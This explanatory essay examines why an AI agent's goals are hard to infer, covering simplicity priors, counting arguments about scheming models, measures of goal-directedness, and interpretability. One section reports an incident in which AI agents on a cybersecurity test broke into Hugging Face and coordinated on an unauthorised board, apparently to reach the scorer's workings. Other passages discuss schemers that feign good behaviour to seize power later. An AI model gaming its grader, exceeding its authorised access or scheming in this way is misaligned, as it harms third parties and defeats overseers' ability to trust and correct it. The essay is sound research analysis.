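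Auditors see only part of a model's policy, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of it. The degenerate pairs therefore matter less in practice, because, like the trivial utility function, they can't help an auditor predict anything new. But the negated pair predicts new behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one, so auditors can't use predictive success to rule it out.

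Knowing how a model was trained gives us a candidate goal that we don't have for people, but the CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin it was trained to reach. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to recover the incentives they had in training, and refines the inferred reward using examples that it scores incorrectly. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show whether the models had adopted those incentives as goals. Training that rewards only behaviour can't favour one planner over another that produces the same behaviour, although the network's structure may make one of them easier to learn.

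Rerunning a model many times helps researchers separate random errors from consistent ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into squared bias and variance. If the right answer is 10 and a model always answers 13, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. If it answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The paper equates errors dominated by bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a consistent error can also come from a flaw in the planner, as in the third observer's account of the corridor agent, so repeated runs can show that an error is systematic without showing whether it comes from R or p.

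For some safety purposes, it may be enough to know what a model might do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when we can't fully infer an agent's picture of the world from its behaviour. If every account of the agent that fits its behaviour rules out a dangerous action, an engineer can rely on that without choosing between the accounts. If only some of them rule it out, the engineer needs more evidence or an assumption about how the model errs.

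## Why simplicity depends on the language of description

An account of an agent is simple if it is short when written down, and its length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the account they prefer is the single character 0 and every rival is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann proved their simplicity results for "reasonable" programming languages, but they grant that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

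### The invariance theorem

As a formula, the *simplicity prior* that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit is:

weight of h ∝ 2^(−K(h))

Here K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h in a chosen *description language*. The *invariance theorem* limits how much that choice matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

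|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest program for x in B gives a program for x in A. This program is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter. The same holds with A and B swapped, so c need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter, whatever x is.

But the theorem puts no limit on c. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) considers a string of a million random bits. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for it, so given random input, it would print the string with probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Müller then describes a second computer, which prints the string as soon as it reads a 0. If it reads a 1, it treats the rest of its input as a program for the ordinary computer. The second computer can still run every program, but given random input, it prints the string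 with probability greater than one half. A longer string would make c even larger.

### Two languages for the corridor

Even a small constant matters when descriptions are short. Suppose language A describes the goal "coin" in 3 bits and "right-hand end" in 10, while language B takes 10 bits for "coin" and 3 for "right-hand end". Each description differs by only 7 bits between the languages. But a simplicity prior in A favours the coin by 2⁷, or 128 to 1, and one in B favours the end by 128 to 1. Now suppose we watch the agent in levels where the two goals predict different behaviour, and each observation favours the coin 2 to 1:

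| Observations | Odds of "coin" against "end", starting from A | Odds starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 to 1 | 1 to 128 |
| 7 | 16,384 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 14 | 2,097,152 to 1 | 128 to 1 |

After 14 observations, B's user has reached the odds A's user started with. Their odds still differ by a factor of 16,384, but both users are now confident that the agent wants the coin.

"It wants the end" and the third observer's account predict the same behaviour everywhere, so observations can't bring users of different languages together in this way. If the first ascription is 7 bits shorter than the second in one language and 7 bits longer in another, users of the two languages will favour different ascriptions by 128 to 1, however long they watch.

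### Grue

Languages can also differ in which categories they treat as basic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for emeralds not examined by then.

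"Green" looks simpler than "grue" in our language because the definition of "grue" mentions a time. But someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define green as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" mentions the time.

One can invent goals in the same way. A *coinend* is a coin before midnight and the right-hand end of the corridor afterwards, and an *endcoin* is the reverse. An agent that chases the coin all day, wherever we put it, may want the coin or the coinend. The first goal is shorter to describe in English, while the second is shorter in a language that has words for coinends and endcoins but not for coins. This is only underdetermination, because the agent's behaviour after midnight will distinguish the two goals. But anyone who has to decide before midnight whether to trust the agent needs a reason to prefer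 one language.

### An attempt to rank the languages

Müller's second computer looks contrived, and he tried to explain why without relying on taste. This computer can imitate the ordinary computer with one extra bit, but the ordinary computer needs the whole million-bit string to imitate it. Perhaps a computer is unnatural to the extent that other computers need long programs to imitate it.

Müller turned this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal computer, meaning one that can imitate all the others. The computer receives random bits as input. After reading a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that computer. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled in the long run, that share could measure how natural the computer is. Averaging over all computers, weighted by their shares, would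 then give a measure of simplicity that didn't depend on choosing one computer.

He proved that no such shares exist. There is an endless chain of universal computers that the walk leaves with probability 1/2 at the first computer, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. Otherwise, it moves to the next computer in the chain. The probabilities of leaving shrink so fast that a walk starting at the first computer has about a 29% chance of following the chain forever.

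The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. If one set works, renaming all the outputs by a fixed rule gives another that works equally well. Renaming could also turn A into B. If we swap what the codes for "coin" and "right-hand end" stand for, which computers can imitate which stays the same. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove language dependence will fail for this reason. His theorems cover only his own method, but the wider conclusion is plausible because facts about how computers imitate each other don't include what their outputs stand for.

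Other researchers have aimed for less. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a universal computer amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and suggests that it is easier to argue that an encoding scheme is natural than that a computer is. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) raises the possibility that the constant is small between natural programming languages. A small constant would matter little for long objects, but a difference of 7 bits was enough to reverse the odds on the corridor agent.

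### Evidence about a fact, or part of the fact

How serious this dependence on language is depends on what we use simplicity for. Someone who uses it as a guide to truth thinks the agent has a particular goal, whatever language we use to describe it, and uses a simplicity prior to estimate what that goal is. On this view, a poor choice of language means we need more evidence to identify the goal. If no evidence could distinguish two ascriptions, we may never correct a mistake, but there is still a fact about which goal the agent has.

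According to interpretationism, a system has whatever desires the best interpretation attributes to it. If simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation best, then it helps make an ascription of desires correct, and not only helps us guess which one is correct. So when two ascriptions fit all of an agent's behaviour equally well, changing the language of description could change which one is correct by changing which is simpler.

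Lewis accepted a similar result about grammar in 1975. Two grammars can assign the same truth conditions to every sentence but different meanings to the sentences' parts. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, quotes Lewis's view that such meanings are "no more objective than our notion of a best grammar". Williams sees an advantage in this, because if our standards for judging theories help to fix the facts about meaning, it is unsurprising that applying those standards is a good way to discover those facts. Someone who treats simplicity as a guide to truth has to explain why agents should tend to have goals with short descriptions in our language.

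Dennett's test for real patterns requires a short description, so it also depends on the choice of language. On Müller's second computer, a million random bits can be described in one bit, so if the test allows any language, every string contains a pattern. An interpretationist therefore has to find a privileged language, accept that what an agent wants is relative to a language, or say that what the agent wants is indeterminate wherever the acceptable languages give different answers.

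### Candidates for a privileged language

Lewis ran into the problem that simplicity depends on language in his theory of laws of nature, which says that the laws belong to the theory that best combines simplicity with information. As Williams explains, anyone can make a physical theory T trivially simple by inventing a predicate F that means "is such that T is true". T then follows from "something is F". In 1983 Lewis ruled this out by requiring a canonical language whose predicates stand only for *perfectly natural* properties, which he expected physics to identify. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in that language.

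This proposal is the most direct answer to Goodman. If green is more natural than grue, it is more natural for everyone, including people who grew up using "grue". The proposal also counts against Davidson's shifted interpretation of "Rome", because that interpretation takes slightly longer to state.

Appealing to natural properties presupposes that the world itself divides properties into natural and unnatural ones, a division Lewis took to be more or less basic. Even after physics has supplied the list of natural properties, choices remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* observe that the ranking of properties by naturalness may change significantly depending on which ways of building complex predicates are allowed.

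Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the proposal has "severe limitations". One of his objections, summarised in Drobňák's (2022) *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, uses an interpretation built from arithmetic. Because this interpretation doesn't reshuffle the intended one, it need not be longer in the way the shifted "Rome" is. Williams argues that there could be worlds much like ours in which it would count as the best interpretation, even though the inhabitants seem to be talking about ordinary things.

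These objections concern words, but using natural properties to identify goals also causes problems. Defining a coin in terms of charge and mass would take an enormous number of symbols, while defining the end of a corridor may take fewer. The canonical language might therefore favour "end" for reasons unrelated to the agent. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only through his theory of rationality. If so, naturalness may matter to goals because some goals are more reasonable to have than others, which is again an appeal to charity.

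One could use the vocabulary of physics without accepting Lewis's metaphysics. The main reason to do so is that the same physics applies to the agent, the corridor and every observer, and nobody developed it to support a theory of goals. But this choice assumes that physics has only one vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* notes that Lewis looked to physics for properties, whereas physicists work with magnitudes such as mass. Müller points out that one can describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a string that is simple under one scheme may be less simple under the other.

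**Human concepts.** Goodman's own answer to grue was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many more predictions. Describing goals in human concepts makes sense because people make and use the ascriptions. It also suits language models, which learned from human writing. It is less suitable for a CoinRun agent, which receives only pixels and may not divide the screen into coins and walls. If simplicity in human concepts is meant to be a guide to truth, the agent's categories must resemble ours. An interpretationist doesn't need that assumption, but then what the agent wants depends partly on which concepts people happen to have.

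One could measure a goal's simplicity by how much of the network it takes up. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this *parameter simplicity*. An algorithm is simpler if the network encodes it with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. He contrasts this with measuring how long the algorithm would be if rewritten in a language like Python. Parameter simplicity avoids the arbitrary step of translating the network into an outside language, and it measures a resource that training has to divide among different tasks. But researchers would have to establish which parameters encode the goal, and there may be several equally good ways of dividing a network into features.

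Training favors some of the functions that fit its data over others. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard reporting that random settings of a network's parameters are more likely to produce functions that score as simple on a practical measure of compressibility. If we weight goals by how often training produces them, we don't have to choose the weights ourselves. Two people who disagree about how often training produces coin-seekers can check by training a thousand agents and counting the coin-seekers.

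If two ascriptions of goals fit the same policy, the policy's frequency can't favour either, so some other way to tell which agents are coin-seekers is still needed. Carlsmith also points out that the usual explanation for a bias towards simplicity doesn't extend to goals. Such a bias helps a network learn about the world if the patterns in the world are simple, but there are no "true goals" for it to learn. And if "simple" just means "likely to come out of training", which Carlsmith calls *trivial simplicity*, the claim that training favours simple goals is true by definition.

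### Counting the goals of a schemer

The choice of language affects an argument about whether advanced AI systems will deceive the people who train them. Carlsmith defines a *schemer* as a model that aims for high reward in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a model produced by standard methods would be a schemer if it was goal-directed, understood its situation, and was somewhat more capable than people.

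One reason to expect schemers is the *counting argument*. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model has to want coins, reward, or something closely connected to them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well now could help it get any of these later. More goals lead to scheming than to doing well without scheming, so other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

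Carlsmith doubts the strict version of this argument, which assumes that training is equally likely to select any model that scores well. Someone whose town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Similarly, even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind, 100 steps of training that each halved the remaining possibilities could offset the difference. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, that the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility, even if they don't determine how likely it is.

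Another argument appeals to simplicity: nearly any long-term goal can motivate a schemer, so training could produce one with a very simple goal. Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters this would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, if only to seem honest, so it saves parameters only by pointing its motivation at a different concept it already has. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

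Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small, and it is very small as a share of the network's capacity. But under a simplicity prior that weights goals by 2 to the minus their length in bits, a 50-bit saving gives odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about a quadrillion to one. The saving would matter that much only if training really weighted goals this way, which Carlsmith doesn't assume. He is also sceptical of the predictions that follow from a strong preference for simplicity. For example, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained entirely on gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen.

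### Belrose and Pope's reply

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Their example is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Yet networks do learn to add. Researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training tends not to produce them.

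They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to all possible outcomes when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes, and choosing a division is another way of choosing a language. If the corridor agent's possible goals are "coin" and "end", each gets a probability of one half. If we split "end" into "the last cell", "the wall" and "as far right as possible", the coin's probability falls to a quarter, though we have learned nothing about the agent.

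Belrose and Pope also deny that a model has a separate inner goal that training could fill in with "coins" or "paperclips". They call the opposing view *goal realism* and their own *goal reductionism*. On their view, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and describing its goals is a way of categorising patterns in its behaviour. Even an explicit inner objective needn't describe what the whole system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans with a language model and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, given enough plans, the planner would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than plot against people who might sue.

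Goal reductionism is close to interpretationism, and Belrose and Pope cite Dennett as an ally. If they are right, counting possible goals means counting descriptions, and the total depends on the vocabulary used. But schemers could still exist. An AI that behaved well in training and seized power later would be just as dangerous if its behavior came from habits.

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that counting and simplicity are equivalent if one counts in the right way. A shorter description leaves more bits free, so more programs of a given length begin with it. In language A, for example, 128 ten-bit strings begin with the 3-bit code for "coin", while only one is the 10-bit code for "right-hand end". This gives odds of 128 to 1, the same as the simplicity prior. Counting this way doesn't imply that networks fail at addition, because simple functions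 correspond to more settings of the parameters. But the result still depends on the language, since counting in B would reverse the odds.

Another commenter asks why the number of possible goals matters once goals are weighted by simplicity, and gives CoinRun as a case where pessimism about goals went too far. Countless strange goals fit the training levels even after the researchers moved the coin in 2% of them, yet the agent learned to pursue the coin. The reply is that the CoinRun agent couldn't scheme. A model that can scheme may give the right answers in training regardless of what it wants, so good training results would do little to narrow down its goal.

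*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) presents the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope think the success of deep learning gives us such a reason. But most of that success is like the agent's behaviour before midnight, because tests that resemble training can't distinguish a model that wants the coin from one that wants the coinend, or an honest model from a schemer that is waiting for an opportunity.

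Belrose and Pope also give an argument that doesn't rely on such tests. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. If so, scheming takes a long description in the language that training favours. They make this argument only briefly, and it may not hold for a model that already reasons about its situation, since the same reasoning could produce good behaviour in training and a sudden change afterwards.

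## Fitting goals to what models choose

Researchers have tried to measure whether a system's behaviour fits a goal, first with simple agents in grids and later with language models. Every measure compares the goal with another explanation, such as a mechanical rule or random choice, and the result depends heavily on which alternative the researchers pick.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* responds to its inputs by a direct rule, while an *agent* has a reward function and mostly takes actions that serve it. The observer proceeds as follows:

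1. Work out how probable the behaviour would be for each possible device, and average the results, giving more weight to devices that seemed more plausible beforehand. Call the average M_d.
2. Do the same for agents with each possible goal. An agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and a worse one with probability ε, and the observer averages over ε too. Call this average M_g.
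3. Treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely beforehand, which gives

probability of "agent" = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could want any one of the balloons, while a device could respond only to its last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. The odds also favoured "agent" when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. They favoured "device" when the triangle ran in circles.

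In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This path was about a trillion times as probable for a device as for an agent with a fixed goal. When the observer allowed agents to change goals along the way, the same path gave odds of about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of "agent". The verdict therefore depended on what the observer assumed about how agents plan.

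The result also depends on which candidate goals are listed. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a more general version that weights devices by the length of their programs. A device's program can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device then takes only a limited number of extra bits. If the prior also penalises devices for long running times, the opposite problem arises, and everything may look like an agent because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning. They suggest fixing this by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. Langosco and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison in their grid world.

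### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better we predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time.

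1. Choose the decision to explain (which way the mouse goes), the outcome it might care about (whether it gets the cheese), and a utility function for that outcome, such as 1 for cheese and −1 for none.
2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible about the mouse beyond its level of success.
3. Pick whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best. Here it is the one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
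4. Subtract the score for guessing at random, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting it. MEG is the same for a utility function and its negation, so it can't exclude the negated pair that Armstrong and Mindermann described. MacDermott and colleagues mention that MEG could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance, which would amount to a small principle of charity.

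The corridor agent shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose it has nine steps to reach cell 10. It always steps right, so its MEG is the highest possible, 9 × 0.69 or about 6.2, whether we suppose it wants the coin or the end. Now compare an agent with a device, as Orseau and colleagues do, where the only device considered steps right with some fixed but unknown probability. Averaged over all values of that probability, the device takes nine steps right with probability 1/10. So does an agent that takes the best step with some fixed but unknown probability. The observer is left at 50% on whether it is an agent or a device, and a million more steps would not change that. MEG is high because the agent is far more predictable than a random walker, but the second comparison is with a simple rule that predicts its steps equally well.

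MEG also depends on the choice of outcomes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, which is the trivial utility function again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables other than the policy's actions, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. But if those variables leave out what the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

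MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system's MEG score is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. An agent that pursues a goal for next week will therefore also seem to pursue whatever has to happen tomorrow to achieve it, and we can't tell from MEG which it wants for its own sake.

The other result comes from a grid with a cliff. The researchers enlarged the region that counted as the goal and measured agents that were optimal for each version. MEG for the true reward fell as the region grew, since more policies would have done well by accident. But MEG stayed high when the researchers searched for the utility function that maximized it. Each agent had gone to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares alone, which is a narrower goal than the reward it was optimal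 for.

### Goals that a prompt supplies

With language models, researchers can state a goal in the prompt and check how well the model pursues it. A model that fails may lack the motivation to pursue the goal or the ability to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these two explanations by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. Suppose a model can measure blocks accurately and stack them in order of height. If it builds a badly ordered tower because it skipped the measuring, it counts as less than fully goal-directed. The paper tested leading models of the time from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

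The definition helps separate wants from errors because it estimates part of the planner independently. But combining two skills may require a further skill. A model that measures well and stacks well might lose track of its measurements when it has to do both, and the test would count this as unwillingness.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests one agent in more varied conditions. The agent kept pursuing its goal when the environment changed in ways that left the task equally hard, and it coped with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. "It wants the goal it was given" therefore fits this agent fairly well, with exceptions. An agent drawn to a decoy might have mistaken it for the goal, or might be attracted to things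 of that kind, as Brown and Young's agents were to features of their earlier targets.

### Utilities fitted to stated choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state each model would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose one outcome over the other.

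They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by one unit of the combined spread (the denominator), the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

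Larger models had more decided preferences and were less likely to have cyclic ones, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model tossed a fair coin for each pair. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". None of their 23 models is current, and the trend with scale suggests that newer ones could be even more consistent, though that needs testing.

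Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined surveys meant to measure which culture's values a language model shares and found them unreliable. They tested whether the results reflected the model or the survey's design, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicted agreement on others, and whether prompts could reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They called for systematic robustness checks.

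The finding concerned cultural attitudes, so it doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues. Both could be right, because a model might rank three outcomes x, y, z when asked in one format and z, y, x when asked in another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so the model would look coherent in each format, but averaging the two would make it look indifferent among the three outcomes.

### What a good fit would show

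A Thurstonian fit to 500 outcomes has only about 1,000 adjustable numbers to account for 124,750 possible pairs, so arbitrary answers to each pair would not fit. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the fitted utilities against the model's preferences instead of relying on the absence of cycles. If the fit is good, the answers contain a pattern in Dennett's sense, because a short list of scores replaces a long list of choices.

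But many patterns would fit equally well. A program that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle, and neither would one that always chose the option the average person would like better. The scores show how a model ranks the descriptions, but not the criterion it uses. A chatbot that wants people to flourish could give the same 500 scores as one that wants to write what someone with that goal would write. To tell them apart, we would need choices on which they differ, and probably actions as well as answers, since Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on the models' stated preferences. The same ambiguity remains when researchers infer rewards from a language model's outputs, as in *Learning from Failures*.

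The size of the scores is also uncertain. The strength of a preference is estimated from how consistently the model chooses, but choices can also be consistent because the comparison is easy. If a model chooses $11 over $10 every time, the fit must put the two means far apart relative to the spread, although the extra dollar may matter very little.

Swapping the order of the options to average out the effect of position involves a further normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so the fit would show indifference. That seems sensible if the habit is an error, but one could also say that the model wants to answer "A" and doesn't care about the outcomes.

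### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents.

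Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes while it works out what to do.

One reason to doubt that the agents aimed to steal solutions is that they had little use for them. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. As far as METR could tell, this belief was false, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test, but not what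 the agents believed, might have concluded that the agents didn't want to pass. The false belief is a plausible rival explanation because the agents repeatedly wrote it down and planned around it.

METR used AI agents to tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
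| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the first two tags. An AI agent picked a primary motive for each, choosing the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records of runs for roughly 30%. METR considers these two motives hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted the records for what they revealed about scoring. The agents often had no clear plan and only broadly hoped to find something useful.

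It is also unclear whose success the agents wanted. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That fits an agent that cares mostly about its own score and has given up on it. Other agents wrote about helping their peers or obeying the collective. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain this behaviour, but METR did not investigate how it arose in training.

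METR's staff did not have time to check the tags in detail. The AI agents that produced the tags ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones. The broad finding that most of the agents were interested in the scorer seems safer than the 60/30 split, because it doesn't require judging which of two overlapping motives came first.

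METR also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. With access, METR could have offered fresh copies a choice between a file of solutions and the scorer's source code, and counted how many opened each.

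## Several mechanistic explanations of one network

When a system's behaviour is consistent with several goals, researchers can look inside the network. As with Alice's poker algorithm, this settles what the system wants only if the correct explanations of how it works agree on the details relevant to its goal.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to supply such accounts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, so nobody has a blueprint to check an explanation against. An explanation has to identify an algorithm and the parts of the network that carry it out. Two teams could study the same network by the same standards and disagree about both.

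### A network with two hidden neurons

The function XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 comes on if at least one input is 1, and neuron 2 comes on if both are. The output neuron comes on when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off.

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
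| 0 | 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | on | off | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | on | off | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | on | on | 0 |

The natural explanation is that the network computes "A or B" and "A and B", and returns 1 if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false.

A *circuit* is a part of a network that connects inputs to outputs. Researchers look for circuits that still produce the behaviour when they remove the rest of the network. An *alignment map* matches activations (the values that neurons take) to values of the algorithm's variables. Here it pairs neuron 1 with "A or B" and neuron 2 with "A and B".

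An *interchange intervention* tests the map. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the donor, and records a neuron's activation. She then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces that neuron's activation with the recorded one. Suppose the base is A = 1, B = 0, which gives an output of 1, and the donor is A = 1, B = 1. If she copies neuron 2's activation from the donor, both neurons are on and the output drops to 0. The same swap in the algorithm leaves "A or B" true and makes "A and B" true, so the algorithm also returns 0.

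The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and donor pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. In this example they agree on all 16 pairs. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network when corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects.

Algorithms can fail this test. A rival algorithm works out "A without B" and "B without A" and returns 1 if either is true. It gives the right output for all four inputs. But if we match "A without B" with neuron 1 and "B without A" with neuron 2, then swap neuron 2's value, the network and the algorithm agree on only 10 of the 16 pairs of inputs. Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input.

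In another alternative that passes, the network computes "neither input is on" and "both inputs are on", and returns 1 unless one of these is true. "Neither" is true exactly when neuron 1 is off, so every swap gives the predicted output. This explanation differs from the natural one only in which state of neuron 1 it labels "true".

### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained networks on XOR and similar functions and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. One search started with circuits and then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates. The other started with algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Their main example was an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each:

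| What one might expect to be unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit that computes XOR | 85 circuits with perfect accuracy |
| The interpretation of a circuit | About 536 per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm that matches the network | Both of the two algorithms they tried |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect mappings for the two algorithms together |

The circuits and their interpretations alone give more than 45,000 explanations of a network that computes one of the simplest functions there is.

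As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped the denser circuits.

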